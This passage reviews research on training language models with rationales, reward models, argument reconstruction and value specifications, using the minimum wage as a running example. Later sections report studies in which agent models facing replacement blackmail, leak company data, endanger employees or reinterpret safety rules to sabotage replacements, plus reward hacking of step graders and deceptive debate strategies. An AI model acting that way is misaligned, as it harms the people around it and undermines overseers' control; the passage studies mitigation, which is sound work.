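Some later methods also use incorrect solutions. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of the field, describes V-STaR, which trains a second model to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones and improves accuracy by 4 to 17 percent on common code and mathematics tests. Training the second model still requires an answer key to show which solutions were correct.

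### Rationales from a larger model

A small model can also learn from rationales written by a larger one. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) trained small T5 models to predict labels and to write rationales as two separate tasks. On a difficult set of sentence pairs, one of these models beat Google's PaLM, which was 45 times larger, after training on half of the available unlabelled examples. Models trained on labels alone often needed more data or more parameters to do as well.

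Later work suggests that the benefit depends on the training method and shrinks as models grow. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* used 34 Chinese datasets and 252,507 rationales, written by a commercial model that was shown the correct labels. On tasks they had trained on, models did worse when each training record combined the label with a rationale, before or after it, than when it contained the label alone. Only the method with separate losses for labels and rationales always helped. It raised average accuracy by 3.6 points for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and by 0.4 points for the largest (32 billion).

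The same study then left one task at a time out of the training data and tested the models on it. Averaged over the four left-out tasks, the scores were:

| Parameters | Before training | Labels alone | Labels and rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.3 | 35.8 | 43.9 |
| 1.8 billion | 40.7 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 62.0 | 73.2 | 74.3 |

Rationales added 8.1 points to the smallest model's score but only 1.1 to the largest's. Each score comes from one training run, and the models with rationales trained on more text, so length may account for some of the gain. On the task of identifying which side of an issue a text takes, rationales raised the largest model's score from 87.0 to 89.4. That task concerns disputes, but its answers can be checked, since a text attacking minimum wages opposes them whether or not its argument is good.

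Even models trained on rationales did better when they answered directly. On the tasks they had trained on, writing out their reasoning first lowered their scores by 11.5 points for the smallest model and 3.7 for the largest. The researchers found that most of the mistakes they sampled came from misreading part of the text, and fewer came from faulty logic. A model that argues at length about the minimum wage has more chances to get a detail wrong.

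*Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (Yang, Glockner and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned about 700 versions of two models to give a label and an explanation, then tested them on 19 datasets from outside the training data, including claims about climate change and COVID-19. As few as 128 training examples per label worked about as well as the full training set, or better. The choice of training data mattered more than the method of picking examples from it. For instance, a model trained on e-SNLI scored 82.8 on test questions from the same source but 54.3 on the new datasets. Training on a fact-checking dataset gave scores of 58.9 and 59.9 respectively.

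This matters for contested claims because the fact-checking questions ask whether a given piece of evidence supports a claim, and people can sometimes agree about that while disagreeing about the claim itself. But the climate dataset had the lowest reported agreement between human labellers (0.33, where 1 is perfect), and the best model scored only 51.3 on it. Yang and colleagues also trained every model on explanations, without a label-only group for comparison, so their results don't show whether the explanations helped.

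Cohen and Hope did include such a group in their experiment on research problems, which also lack an answer key. They tested their models on 156 problems from papers too recent to be in the models' training data. GPT-5 scored the proposed solutions from 1 to 10 without being told which model had written them. For Qwen3-32B, adding rationales raised novelty from 3.09 to 3.80 and technical detail from 3.22 to 4.05. Feasibility rose less, from 6.89 to 7.18. The original model scored higher than both trained versions on all three measures, at 4.21, 4.53 and 7.21, so the rationales reduced the damage from training but didn't produce a net improvement.

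The experiment has no answer key, so it uses a language model as judge, both to score the final solutions and to supply most of the reward during training. A developer could do the same with arguments about the minimum wage, but the scores would then reflect the judge's preferences. Cohen and Hope extracted 32,557 rationales from papers, but in an audit of a sample, a language model judged only 74 percent to be the scientists' own justification.

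### Grading the answer or the steps

STaR's filter looks only at the final answer, which makes it a form of outcome supervision. Process supervision gives feedback on each step of the reasoning. In both cases, developers often train a separate reward model to do the grading. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the two kinds as follows:

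> *Outcome*: p = ORM(q, x)

> *Process*: pₜ = PRM([q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁], xₜ)

The outcome reward model takes a question q and a complete solution x, and estimates the probability p that the final answer is right. The process reward model takes the question and the first t − 1 steps, and estimates the probability that the next step, xₜ, is right. If a solution contains two mistakes that cancel out, a good outcome model will give it a high score, while a good process model will give both steps low scores.

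In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, an early comparison of the two methods, Uesato and colleagues (2022) measured final-answer errors separately from reasoning errors. Outcome feedback reduced final-answer errors with few labels, but reducing reasoning errors required feedback on the steps or something that approximated it. Their rule of thumb is to use outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. By that rule, contested claims call for process feedback, since any measure of success on them is itself disputed.

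Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, made a more controlled comparison. They sampled up to 200 solutions to each mathematics problem and trained three series of reward models on the same solutions. A larger reward model labeled every step for the first series and only the whole solution for the second. The third series used a simple check of the final answer. The models trained on step labels did best at every amount of data. Labels for whole solutions also beat final-answer checking, which accepts solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. Lightman and colleagues caution that their set of problems may exaggerate this weakness. *TextualVerifier* (2025) reports that the process-supervised model from Lightman and colleagues reached 78.2 percent on a test of competition mathematics, a leading result at the time.

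Step graders have since proved less reliable than this suggests. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that they usually fail on mathematics harder than the standard datasets, and do worse than an ordinary language model prompted to criticise each step. Training against them can also lead to reward hacking. According to *VeriGate* (2026), models trained directly against step graders can learn to raise their scores by exploiting the graders' mistakes, without reasoning any better.

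One response is to replace the learned grader with a fixed rule. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks each step of a program against the kinds of input and output declared for that step. Another response is to return to rewarding outcomes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model only for correctly judging whether a whole solution is right, and the model's written judgements of individual steps improve as a by-product. This works when the validity of the steps determines the outcome, and the outcome must still be known.

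Researchers have also used step grading outside mathematics. *BioPRM* (2026) applies it to laboratory protocols in biology, and *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) applies it to medical notes written by a language model. In one medical example, the grader scored a made-up referral to a neurologist at 0.03 out of 1. These fields are messier than mathematics, but graders can still check steps against facts, such as whether a patient received a referral.

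### Without an answer key

Neither method transfers directly to contested claims. A developer could run STaR on the minimum-wage question with "Yes" as the official answer, but the filter would keep any argument that ends in "Yes". A capable model can write such an argument whenever the prompt asks for one, so c in the formula above is close to 1 and the filter barely improves the average quality of the arguments. An argument that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs because employers dislike paperwork would pass as easily as one about labour costs.

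Process supervision is hard to apply to contested claims because graders would disagree about some of the steps. They could check that going from $16 to $20 is a 25 percent rise and that an argument reports Dube's estimate correctly, but they would disagree about whether employers who face higher wages replace many workers with machines. If the developer settled such steps by majority vote, the model would learn the majority's views on economics. If the model graded its own arguments, its opinions would replace the graders'.

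Process supervision might still be useful if graders checked only the arithmetic, the reports of evidence and the inferences, and left the disputed premises ungraded. A model trained this way might learn to put its weakest claims among the unchecked premises, but it would at least have to state them.

### Checking that the conclusion follows

Whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on whether the premises are true, so graders can check it even when they disagree about the facts. The argument about labour costs could look like this once someone has written out every step:

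> *Premise 1*: A large rise in the minimum wage makes some low-skilled jobs cost more than they bring in.

> *Premise 2*: Employers cut jobs that cost more than they bring in.

> *Premise 3, usually unstated*: Employers do not add as many low-skilled jobs as they cut.

> *Conclusion*: A large rise in the minimum wage reduces low-skilled employment.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the third premise. Someone who thinks employers hold down wages and hiring can accept the logic but reject that premise, because a minimum wage might lead such employers to hire more people.

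Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, automated this kind of analysis. Their system first looks for fallacies in an argument, then has a language model list its conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. The model translates the list into formal logic. A program called a SAT solver then tests whether the premises could all be true while the conclusion is false, and removes any premise that the proof doesn't use. The system also checks whether the result represents the original accurately, without missing or unnecessary premises. If either check fails, the system sends feedback to the model and tries again. It skips the solver for arguments with errors of formal logic, since they are invalid by definition.

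Ryu and colleagues ran the system on 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, newspaper debates, websites and language models. The arguments had about eight premises on average, and 41 percent of the premises were unstated. They then fine-tuned models to produce the reconstructions, leaving out the fallacious arguments because these made later results worse. Next, they trained the models on seven tests of argument skills, such as judging an argument's quality, finding a missing premise and deciding whether a legal argument is correct. Other models got different training at the first stage, or none. The table shows the average of the seven test scores.

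| First stage of training | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 66.4 |
| The arguments alone | 64.9 | 65.0 |
| The arguments with a free-form analysis | 63.0 | 64.4 |
| The arguments with a reconstruction | 67.2 | 68.8 |

The second row is the most relevant to argument training. These models were trained on thousands of arguments, many of them about contested questions, and gained 1.2 points at one size but lost 1.4 at the other. Learning to reconstruct the same arguments added 3.6 and 2.4 points. Teaching a model to reason about a dispute may therefore require records that lay out how each argument works, not just the arguments themselves. The gains were less consistent when Ryu and colleagues trained chat models on reconstructions and tested them without a second stage. Eleven of 14 scores rose, but one model's score on legal arguments fell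 from 65.4 to 61.8.

None of these tests measured what the models had come to believe about the topics of the arguments. Validity is also a weak filter, because anyone can make an argument valid by adding a premise which says that the conclusion is true if the other premises are. Ryu and colleagues do this deliberately for arguments from examples or analogies, which aren't meant to guarantee their conclusions. The dispute is then about whether the added premise is true, which the solver can't check. Both arguments about the minimum wage would pass with their premises written out in full. A developer could use the system to discard badly built arguments on each side, but not to choose between the sides.

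### Rewarding persuasion

Another way to train a model without an answer key is to reward arguments for convincing a judge. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, compared this with rewarding arguments that lead the judge to the correct answer. In their experiment, two copies of a language model read a story and defended different answers to a question about it. A third copy, which hadn't seen the story, read the debate and chose an answer.

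The experiment changed the debaters' instructions, not the models' weights. It began with 35 short instructions in seven styles, including logic, flattery and deception. In each of 20 rounds, debaters using the instructions competed, the worse half of the instructions dropped out, and a language model wrote variations on the rest. As a control, the experiment kept the losers in one style, deliberately inept argument. Under the persuasion objective, an instruction scored well if debaters using it won, whichever answer they defended. Under the truth objective, a pair of instructions scored well if the judge chose the correct answer.

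Reedi and colleagues then compared the judge's accuracy on the questions used in this process with its accuracy on new ones. Accuracy dropped less with the persuasion objective than with the truth objective in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions. The largest difference was 13.9 points, for the smallest model with three training questions. But with so few questions, a single question changes any one strategy's accuracy by 33 points. With 100 questions, the drop was smaller for persuasion by 0.6 and 3.2 points at two model sizes, and smaller for truth by 1.6 points at the third. A small drop is also less impressive for persuasion than for truth, because the persuasion objective never uses the correct answers and so can't easily overfit to them. However, persuasion's accuracy on new questions often matched or beat that of the truth objective, which does count in its favour.

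The persuasion objective could be applied to contested claims because it needs no answer key. In one run, the instructions that won more debates also tended to make the judge more accurate when both debaters used them, with a correlation of 0.89 across strategies. However, Reedi and colleagues could measure that only because the reading questions had correct answers. The debates also favored the truth, since the story supported one side. On the minimum wage, both sides have studies to cite, and a judge that already leans one way may reward the argument it agrees with.

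Deception is a further risk. In a run with 100 questions, logical strategies led for most of the 20 rounds, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimising for persuasion alone and suggest combining it with a truth objective. That could work for questions about a story, but for questions about the minimum wage there would be no correct answers to score against.

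## Generalization and the principle behind a set of verdicts

Developers who train a model on arguments usually hope that it will carry the reasoning over to cases its training records never mention. The main argument for expecting this has three premises:

> *Verdicts leave the principle open*: Any set of verdicts fits several principles, and these give different answers in new cases.

> *A reason narrows the choice*: Some of those principles don't fit the stated reason.

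> *The model uses the reason*: A model trained on the reason applies it to new cases.

If all three are true, adding reasons to the verdicts should bring the model's answers in new cases closer to what the developer intended.

Suppose a developer trains a model to say that a large rise in the minimum wage reduces low-skilled employment, that rent control reduces the supply of rented homes, and that a price cap on petrol causes shortages. At least three principles would produce those verdicts, but they would lead to different verdicts on other questions.

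| Principle | Would a higher minimum wage cost jobs in a town with one big employer? | Do limits on factory pollution do more harm than good? |
|---|---|---|
| Price controls reduce trade in competitive markets | Not necessarily | No answer |
| Price controls always reduce trade | Yes | No answer |
| Government intervention in markets always backfires | Yes | Yes |

Basic probability theory shows what a reason could add. Let A and B be principles that both predict every verdict in the set V with certainty, and let r be a stated reason.

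> *Verdicts alone*: P(A | V) / P(B | V) = P(A) / P(B)

> *Verdicts and a reason*: P(A | V, r) / P(B | V, r) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(r | A, V) / P(r | B, V)]

P(A) stands for how strongly the model leans towards principle A before fine-tuning. The calculation is a useful idealization of what fine-tuning does. Verdicts alone leave the odds between A and B where pretraining set them, however many such verdicts the developer adds. If B starts out four times as likely as A, but the reason is 20 times as likely under A as under B, A ends up five times as likely as B.

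### Where the argument could fail

Verdicts leave the principle open only if the developer chooses them badly. Adding one more record, which answers "not necessarily" about the town with one big employer, would eliminate two of the three principles in the table, even with no reason attached. Pretraining may also have made the model favour the sensible principle so strongly that the others hardly matter.

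The difficulty is that someone has to know where the principles diverge. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, and so fail to teach what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. If every plausible principle gives the same answer to an example, that example leaves the odds discussed above unchanged. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the document and is testing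 new training methods to teach the values. This plan is not yet evidence that teaching values works better than choosing examples that better distinguish the principles.

A stated reason may also narrow the choice of principle much less than it seems to. The argument that employers cut jobs which cost more than they bring in could come from someone who opposes all government intervention or from someone who objects only to price controls in competitive markets. If both are about equally likely to give it, the ratio P(r | A, V) / P(r | B, V) is close to 1 and the reason barely helps to distinguish the two principles. A reason narrows the choice more when it includes its own conditions, such as "provided that workers can easily change employer", because a general opponent of intervention would be unlikely to add them.

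The most serious objection is to the premise that the model uses the reason, because a model can learn to produce an argument without relying on it. The networks trained on e-SNLI could label unfamiliar sentence pairs while explaining them with nonsense, and when the answer came before the rationale, scrambled rationales helped Wadhwa and colleagues' models nearly as much as coherent ones. Whether larger models do better is an empirical question, and most of the relevant experiments date from 2026.

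### The same cheeses, different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used training chats that expressed preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. They deliberately chose preferences that could have different explanations: valuing things that are cheap and easy to get, liking things associated with American culture, or taste alone.

Li and colleagues wrote two specifications (documents describing how a model should behave). One explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained two copies of a base model, Llama 3.1-8B, each on synthetic documents discussing a different specification. This stage, which they call model spec midtraining, comes after pretraining and before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats.

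The copies generalized differently. The copy trained on text about affordability preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, areas that the cheese chats did not cover. The copy trained on text about American values took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both results held across four training runs.

This is good evidence that a set of verdicts can fit more than one principle, and that text explaining the verdicts can determine which one a model learns. It is weaker evidence that the model learned the principle by connecting the explanation to the verdicts, because documents that praise affordability might make a model favour cheap things whether or not they mention cheese. Li and colleagues partly address this with models trained on the documents and some general instruction data but no cheese chats. These models showed the intended values less, so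 the cheese chats did contribute. Isolating the effect of the explanation would require documents that praise affordability without connecting it to cheese.

The experiment also differs from the usual argument training because it used separate stages for the reasons and the verdicts. A developer could do the same for the minimum wage by training a model first on articles about how labour markets work and then on bare verdicts.

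The affordability and pro-American versions succeed equally by the experiment's own standard. Nothing about cream cheese makes either interpretation the correct one, and the developer's choice of documents determined which values the model learned from the same data.

### From conversations to agents

Li and colleagues also tried the method on behaviour that matters for safety. In their test, a model works as a company's email agent and reads emails indicating that it may be replaced. It can prevent this by leaking company data or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations with one user message and one reply, so the test was well out-of-distribution.

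The specification dealt with self-preservation. It explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Li and colleagues compared models that went through the document stage before fine-tuning with models that were only fine-tuned. The strongest baseline was fine-tuned on conversations that included written reasoning about the specification. The table gives the average percentage of trials with misaligned behaviour.

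| Model | Before this training | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |

The documents helped Qwen2.5-32B a great deal and Qwen3-32B, whose baseline already did well, modestly. On both models, documents followed by conversations without written reasoning did better than conversations with written reasoning. So a model can apparently benefit from reasons that appear elsewhere in its training, even if it isn't trained to write them in its answers.

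The advantage of the document stage shrinks with more fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With the document stage, Qwen3-32B needed about a tenth as many conversations to reach the same results when the conversations included reasoning, and about a sixtieth as many when they didn't. These ratios don't count the documents themselves. With the largest sets of conversations, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misalignment with or without the documents, as long as the conversations included reasoning, so the test was too easy to show any difference. This part of the study used one training run per setting.

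de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, retested two Qwen3-32B models that Li and colleagues had released. Both had learned from conversations with reasoning, and one had gone through the document stage first. Misaligned behaviour was 12.3 percent without the documents and 4.3 percent with them, which broadly supports the original result. The improvement came entirely from data leaks, which fell from 20 percent to zero. The rate of lethal behaviour towards an employee rose from 4.7 to 8.7 percent. A principle that had taken hold in general should have reduced both.

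They also continued training both models on harmless, unrelated examples to see whether the improvement would last. At its worst point, the model trained without the document stage had lost 88 percent of its improvement, compared with 39 percent for the model trained with it. The gap is large, but the comparison rests on a single run. For contested claims, it suggests that a position taught together with its background might survive later training better than one taught through example answers alone.

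### Explanations or more rules

A specification with reasons is usually longer than one without, so its advantage could come from the extra detail. Li and colleagues tested this with three specifications built on the same five rules. The first stated only the rules. The second added the values and motives behind each rule. The third divided each rule into many narrower subrules until it was as long as the second. They used the same amount of training text for all three.

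Explanations and subrules both reduced misaligned behaviour compared with the bare rules. Explanations had a clearer advantage on what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify something harmful. For example, it might treat a rule about protecting the company as permission to sabotage the people replacing the model. The table shows how often policy misuse occurred, in percent.

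| Model | Rules only | Rules and subrules | Rules and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 | 2 | 0 |

This is probably the fairest of these comparisons because it controls for length, and its main result favours reasons less than the headline numbers do. A longer list of specific instructions seems to provide much of the benefit of an explanation. That fits the objection that a developer can specify a principle with well-chosen verdicts. The policy-misuse figures suggest that explanations also help a model recognize when a reading of a rule defeats its purpose, because they state what the rule is for.

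For the minimum wage, the equivalent of subrules would be verdicts on particular cases, such as a small rise in a rich city, a large rise in a poor one, and a large rise in a town where one firm employs most workers. A developer comparing arguments with bare conclusions should include a set of such verdicts, matched in length to the arguments. The token-matched arm described earlier, which repeats "Yes" to many phrasings of the same question, controls for length but doesn't narrow down the principle.

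### Good conduct with and without reasoning

Kutasov and colleagues put reasons into the answers. They wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt an AI agent to do something wrong. Their tests covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22 percent of trials on average.

Kutasov and colleagues began with about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant in very similar scenarios, and used a language model to filter out any in which the assistant misbehaved. Training on the remaining transcripts reduced misconduct only to 15 percent. They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, and deleted these instructions before training. The new responses reasoned more about ethics and values, and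 the best set reduced misconduct to about 3 percent. Results were similar when they cut every dataset to exactly 8,000 transcripts. Tripling the data lowered the rate further, to about 1 percent.

The most efficient dataset looked quite different from the tests, because in it a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to act more freely without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a number, discusses an earlier accident in which an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Training on 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour.

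These results are often summarized as showing that reasons work better than examples, but the experiment doesn't isolate reasons. Three details complicate that reading:

- **Both sets of transcripts contain reasoning.** In a published sample from the plain set, the assistant weighs its goals and refuses to sabotage a rival because this would compromise its integrity. The comparison is between less and more ethical reasoning.
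- **The extra instructions changed the content.** They told the model to work within established rules, be open about what it was doing and leave final decisions to humans. A model trained on the results may have learned to defer to people, which would reduce blackmail whether or not it understood why.
- **Rewriting had a very large effect.** In the advice dataset, Claude drafted each response with a prompt encouraging it to follow Anthropic's constitution (the document describing Claude's intended character), then rewrote it with the relevant part of that document in view. Without the rewriting step, misconduct was 19 percent, about 19 times the rate with it. Skipping a similar revision of the users' questions raised the rate only to 2 percent.

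The rewriting result is the hardest to reconcile with the simple summary. The first drafts also gave advice about dilemmas, presumably with reasons, yet training on them barely helped. The revision made a large difference, perhaps because it gave better reasons, matched one consistent set of principles more closely, or reached firmer conclusions. A cleaner test would keep each rewritten response's recommendation and tone but replace its reasons with another kind of relevant text of the same length.

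Kutasov and colleagues also had some success training on documents. A large collection discussing the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. They included stories partly because narration can show a character's reasons as well as its actions, but they are unsure which features of the stories matter. Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, which is evidence against pure memorization. However, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so some of what they learned remained knowledge about a character.

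The researchers acknowledge several limits. Their experiments mainly used two sizes of Claude model, their tests cover a finite set of scenarios, and they can't fully explain why the methods work. Other companies with different models and training systems might get different results. The researchers also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating.

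### Stating a rule, or any sentence at all

To study the effect on a smaller scale, de la Fuente and Conmy used mathematical questions to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to put its final answers in a box. When trained only on worked examples with boxed answers, the model boxed just 10.3 percent of its answers to other kinds of question, such as requests for gift ideas, apparently because it had learned to use boxes specifically for mathematics.

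They then added one sentence to every training answer, in which the assistant says it always puts its final answer in a box. Boxing on the other questions rose to 94.5 percent. The rate was similar (97.4 percent) when training ignored the boxed answers themselves, so the model didn't need direct practice at producing boxes.

The model probably learns to write the sentence in reply to any question and then behaves consistently with what it has just written. Argument-first training creates this dependence on self-written text, which can spread a lesson very effectively without the model understanding anything. The sentence is also just a rule, without a reason for boxing an answer.

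In the control condition, de la Fuente and Conmy replaced the rule with a remark that the question came from a larger set of problems, and boxing still rose to 62.5 percent. Other irrelevant sentences gave between 21.5 and 44.5 percent. The researchers have no explanation for these results. A comparison between reasons and no reasons can therefore show a large benefit even if the content of the reasons is irrelevant, which is why the mismatched-argument arm is so important.

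Their experiment on animal welfare is closer to a real dispute. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on answers to everyday questions about food, clothing, pets and pest control. In one version, the answers gave explicit weight to animal suffering. Another version kept the recommendations but replaced the concern for animals with practical reasons. In a hypothetical example, both versions recommend a humane mousetrap, the first because glue traps are cruel and the second because they are messy.

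On 200 new prompts, models trained on the welfare reasons expressed more concern for animals than those trained on the practical ones. Some prompts claimed that shrimp don't feel pain, which informed people dispute. The models also answered coding and science questions unrelated to animals normally. Because both groups were trained on answers that contained reasons, this comparison supports the premise that the particular reason given for a verdict affects how the verdict generalizes. But the score measured expressed concern, and training on text full of such concern could be expected to increase it. Counting the models' recommendations in new cases would be a stricter test.

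Training on arguments can also reduce a model's accuracy on unrelated tasks, which is less likely with one-word verdicts. The trained model lost more accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, when GPT-4.1 wrote the welfare reasoning than when the model rewrote the answers itself. But the model's own rewrites taught the welfare concern less strongly. In the experiments with Li and colleagues' data, de la Fuente and Conmy avoided most of this trade-off by mixing in the model's own answers to unrelated questions from the start.

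### Principle or resemblance

A model can give the expected answer in a new case simply because the case resembles one it has seen. Liu and colleagues checked for this in models they had trained on moral judgements. The categories that helped those models most reliably were moral foundations, a few broad concerns, such as fairness or authority, that psychologists use to classify moral views. Naming the foundation first also helped models write rules of thumb, roughly doubling the word overlap with the reference rules on both datasets.

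The foundations should be a good test of whether a model has learned principles, because very different situations can involve the same foundation. Throwing a child out of his own birthday party and hiding marijuana use from one's mother both fall under authority in the data. They share few words, so a model relying on resemblance would be unlikely to connect them.

For each new situation, Liu and colleagues drew a sample of training situations and compared the model's internal representations (the numbers it computes while processing text). When the model predicted verdicts directly, it was more likely to reuse the verdicts of the training situations it represented as most similar, for at least 97 percent of new situations. Adding the foundation made the model less dependent on very close matches, but mostly didn't make the closest matches more likely to share the new situation's foundation.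 They conclude that the improvement still comes from similarity of meaning and not from a grasp of the moral principle.

That conclusion may be too strong. A model that had learned a principle might also represent the cases it covers as similar, so one would expect a link between similarity and verdicts either way. The check on shared foundations is more informative, but it may miss learning that has taken place. In a comparison model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, only about half of the closest matches had the same label as the new review. That is about what chance would give with two labels, yet such models classify new reviews very well. The study also used only situations with a single foundation, whereas a dispute such as the minimum wage can involve fairness, harm and liberty at once.

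Even so, the finding is a warning about test questions. If a model trained on the labour-cost argument gives sensible answers about restaurants in Oregon, it may just be treating Oregon like California. A question about a cap on interest rates would reveal more, because it calls for the same reasoning about prices but shares little of the vocabulary.

### When the principle itself is disputed

Kutasov and colleagues could count any reduction in blackmail as better generalization, because hardly anyone defends blackmail. When a claim is contested, people who accept the verdict may still reject the principle behind it, so a model that applies the principle to new cases has not clearly improved.

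Two people may support a higher minimum wage for different reasons. One wants to reduce poverty, and the other thinks employers owe their workers a fair share of what they produce. They may disagree about replacing the minimum wage with a government payment to low earners. That could satisfy the first supporter, but the second would object that it frees employers from their obligation. If a developer trains a model only on the verdict that the minimum wage should be higher, the model's answer about the replacement will depend on what it learned in pretraining. If the developer adds either supporter's argument, they take a side in a further dispute, probably without users noticing.

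Disputes about facts raise a similar problem. Suppose that California's $20 minimum wage did reduce fast-food employment, but mainly because of conditions particular to that industry. A model trained on the bare conclusion would be right about California, but its prediction for a rural hospital could go either way. A model that had learned the general labour-cost argument would predict job losses at the hospital too, and explain them fluently. The more widely a model applies a reason, the more of its answers a mistake in that reason can affect. Training on bare conclusions isn't safe either, because opinions can spread to other topics even when the training text doesn't argue for a general principle.

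Experimenters can still measure whether a model has learned the principle it was taught, even if nobody can agree on whether the principle is true. They would ask whether its answers in new cases *follow* from the argument in its training data. The cheese experiment suggests a way to do this for the minimum wage, starting with verdicts that both sides accept:

> *Shared verdict 1*: A minimum wage below what everyone already earns does not reduce employment.

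> *Shared verdict 2*: A minimum wage far above what low-skilled workers bring in reduces their employment.

One model would learn these verdicts with the argument from a competitive labour market, and another with the argument from employer wage-setting power. The test questions would concern a moderate rise in a town with one big employer, where the first argument predicts fewer jobs and the second predicts as many or more. If the models gave the same answers, the arguments would not have changed what they learned from the verdicts. If the answers differed, a mismatched-argument arm would help show how much of the difference was due to the arguments' content, and a model trained on the verdicts alone would show which theory it favours by default.

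## How opinions trained without reasons spread to other topics

Models also generalize from opinions that come with few reasons or none. A model trained to say that higher minimum wages destroy jobs may also become harsher about crime, even though none of the training examples mentioned crime. Both the direction and the extent of this spread therefore matter.

### Breadth and amplification

Graham and colleagues proposed two measures of this spread for the models they had fine-tuned on left- or right-leaning economics answers. They put the same open-ended questions to the original GPT-4.1 and the fine-tuned models, and had GPT-4.1 score each reply from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). If s̄ is the average score of a model's replies to question p, the shift is

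> Δ(p) = s̄(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄(p, original model)

*Breadth* is the range of topics outside the training data on which the average shift reliably differs from zero. Both economics models shifted on all ten political and cultural topics tested. The right-leaning model also shifted on all eight groups of everyday questions, such as food and technology habits, and the left-leaning model shifted on seven of them. Neither model moved much on neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing.

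*Amplification* is how much further fine-tuning moves a model than prompting does. To measure it, Graham and colleagues put five training examples in the original model's prompt and told it to keep the same perspective and values on every topic. On new economics questions, prompting produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On the other ten topics, amplification averaged −0.19 for the right-leaning model, because prompting barely moved the original model (−0.01). It averaged only +0.04 for the left-leaning model, because prompting alone moved the original by +0.15.

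Graham and colleagues recommend prompting as a low-compute way to preview the effects of fine-tuning. On crime, it would have predicted the wrong direction, since the right-leaning examples moved the prompted model 0.11 to the left and the fine-tuned model 0.31 to the right.

Three other judge models gave nearly the same pattern, so the direction of the shifts doesn't depend on the choice of judge. Their size is less stable, and with Google's Gemma 3 12B as the base model they averaged only −0.04 and +0.09. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary assistant answers nearly removed GPT-4.1's rightward shift but only halved its leftward one, perhaps because GPT-4.1 already leans left.

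### Economics answers and music answers

The economics answers give reasons for their positions, so this part of the experiment tests training on arguments and can't show how bare conclusions spread to other topics.

Another part comes closer. Graham and colleagues also trained models on 100 casual questions about music, with answers that preferred either country or genres such as hip-hop and indie. Most of the published examples are one or two sentences long. Asked to choose between country and hip-hop, the right-coded assistant replies "Country every time" and adds that the storytelling feels real. That is a reason of sorts, but not one for any political view, and the answers never mention parties, politicians or policy. The shifts were about as large as those from economics:

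| Topic | Economics, right | Music, right | Economics, left | Music, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.30 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Environment | −0.25 | −0.31 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| Education | −0.21 | −0.32 | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | −0.18 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Average of ten topics | −0.20 | −0.22 | +0.20 | +0.15 |

The music models reached that point with roughly a tenth as much training text. On some other tests, the right-coded country-music model moved much further right than its economics counterpart. On the Wahl-O-Mat, a German quiz that matches voters to parties, the original GPT-4.1 and the right-leaning economics model both agreed most with the Greens, while the country-music model agreed most with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the Bundestag. On prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing views, the average extremity score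 was 0.09 for the original model, 0.28 after the economics training and 0.65 after the music training. Someone building a country-music recommender would probably not want this shift.

The comparison shows that a model can acquire a political slant without being trained on political arguments, or even political opinions. It does not establish that opinions spread further when they lack reasons, because the two sets also differ in topic and tone, and the researchers picked musical tastes that they expected to signal a political identity.

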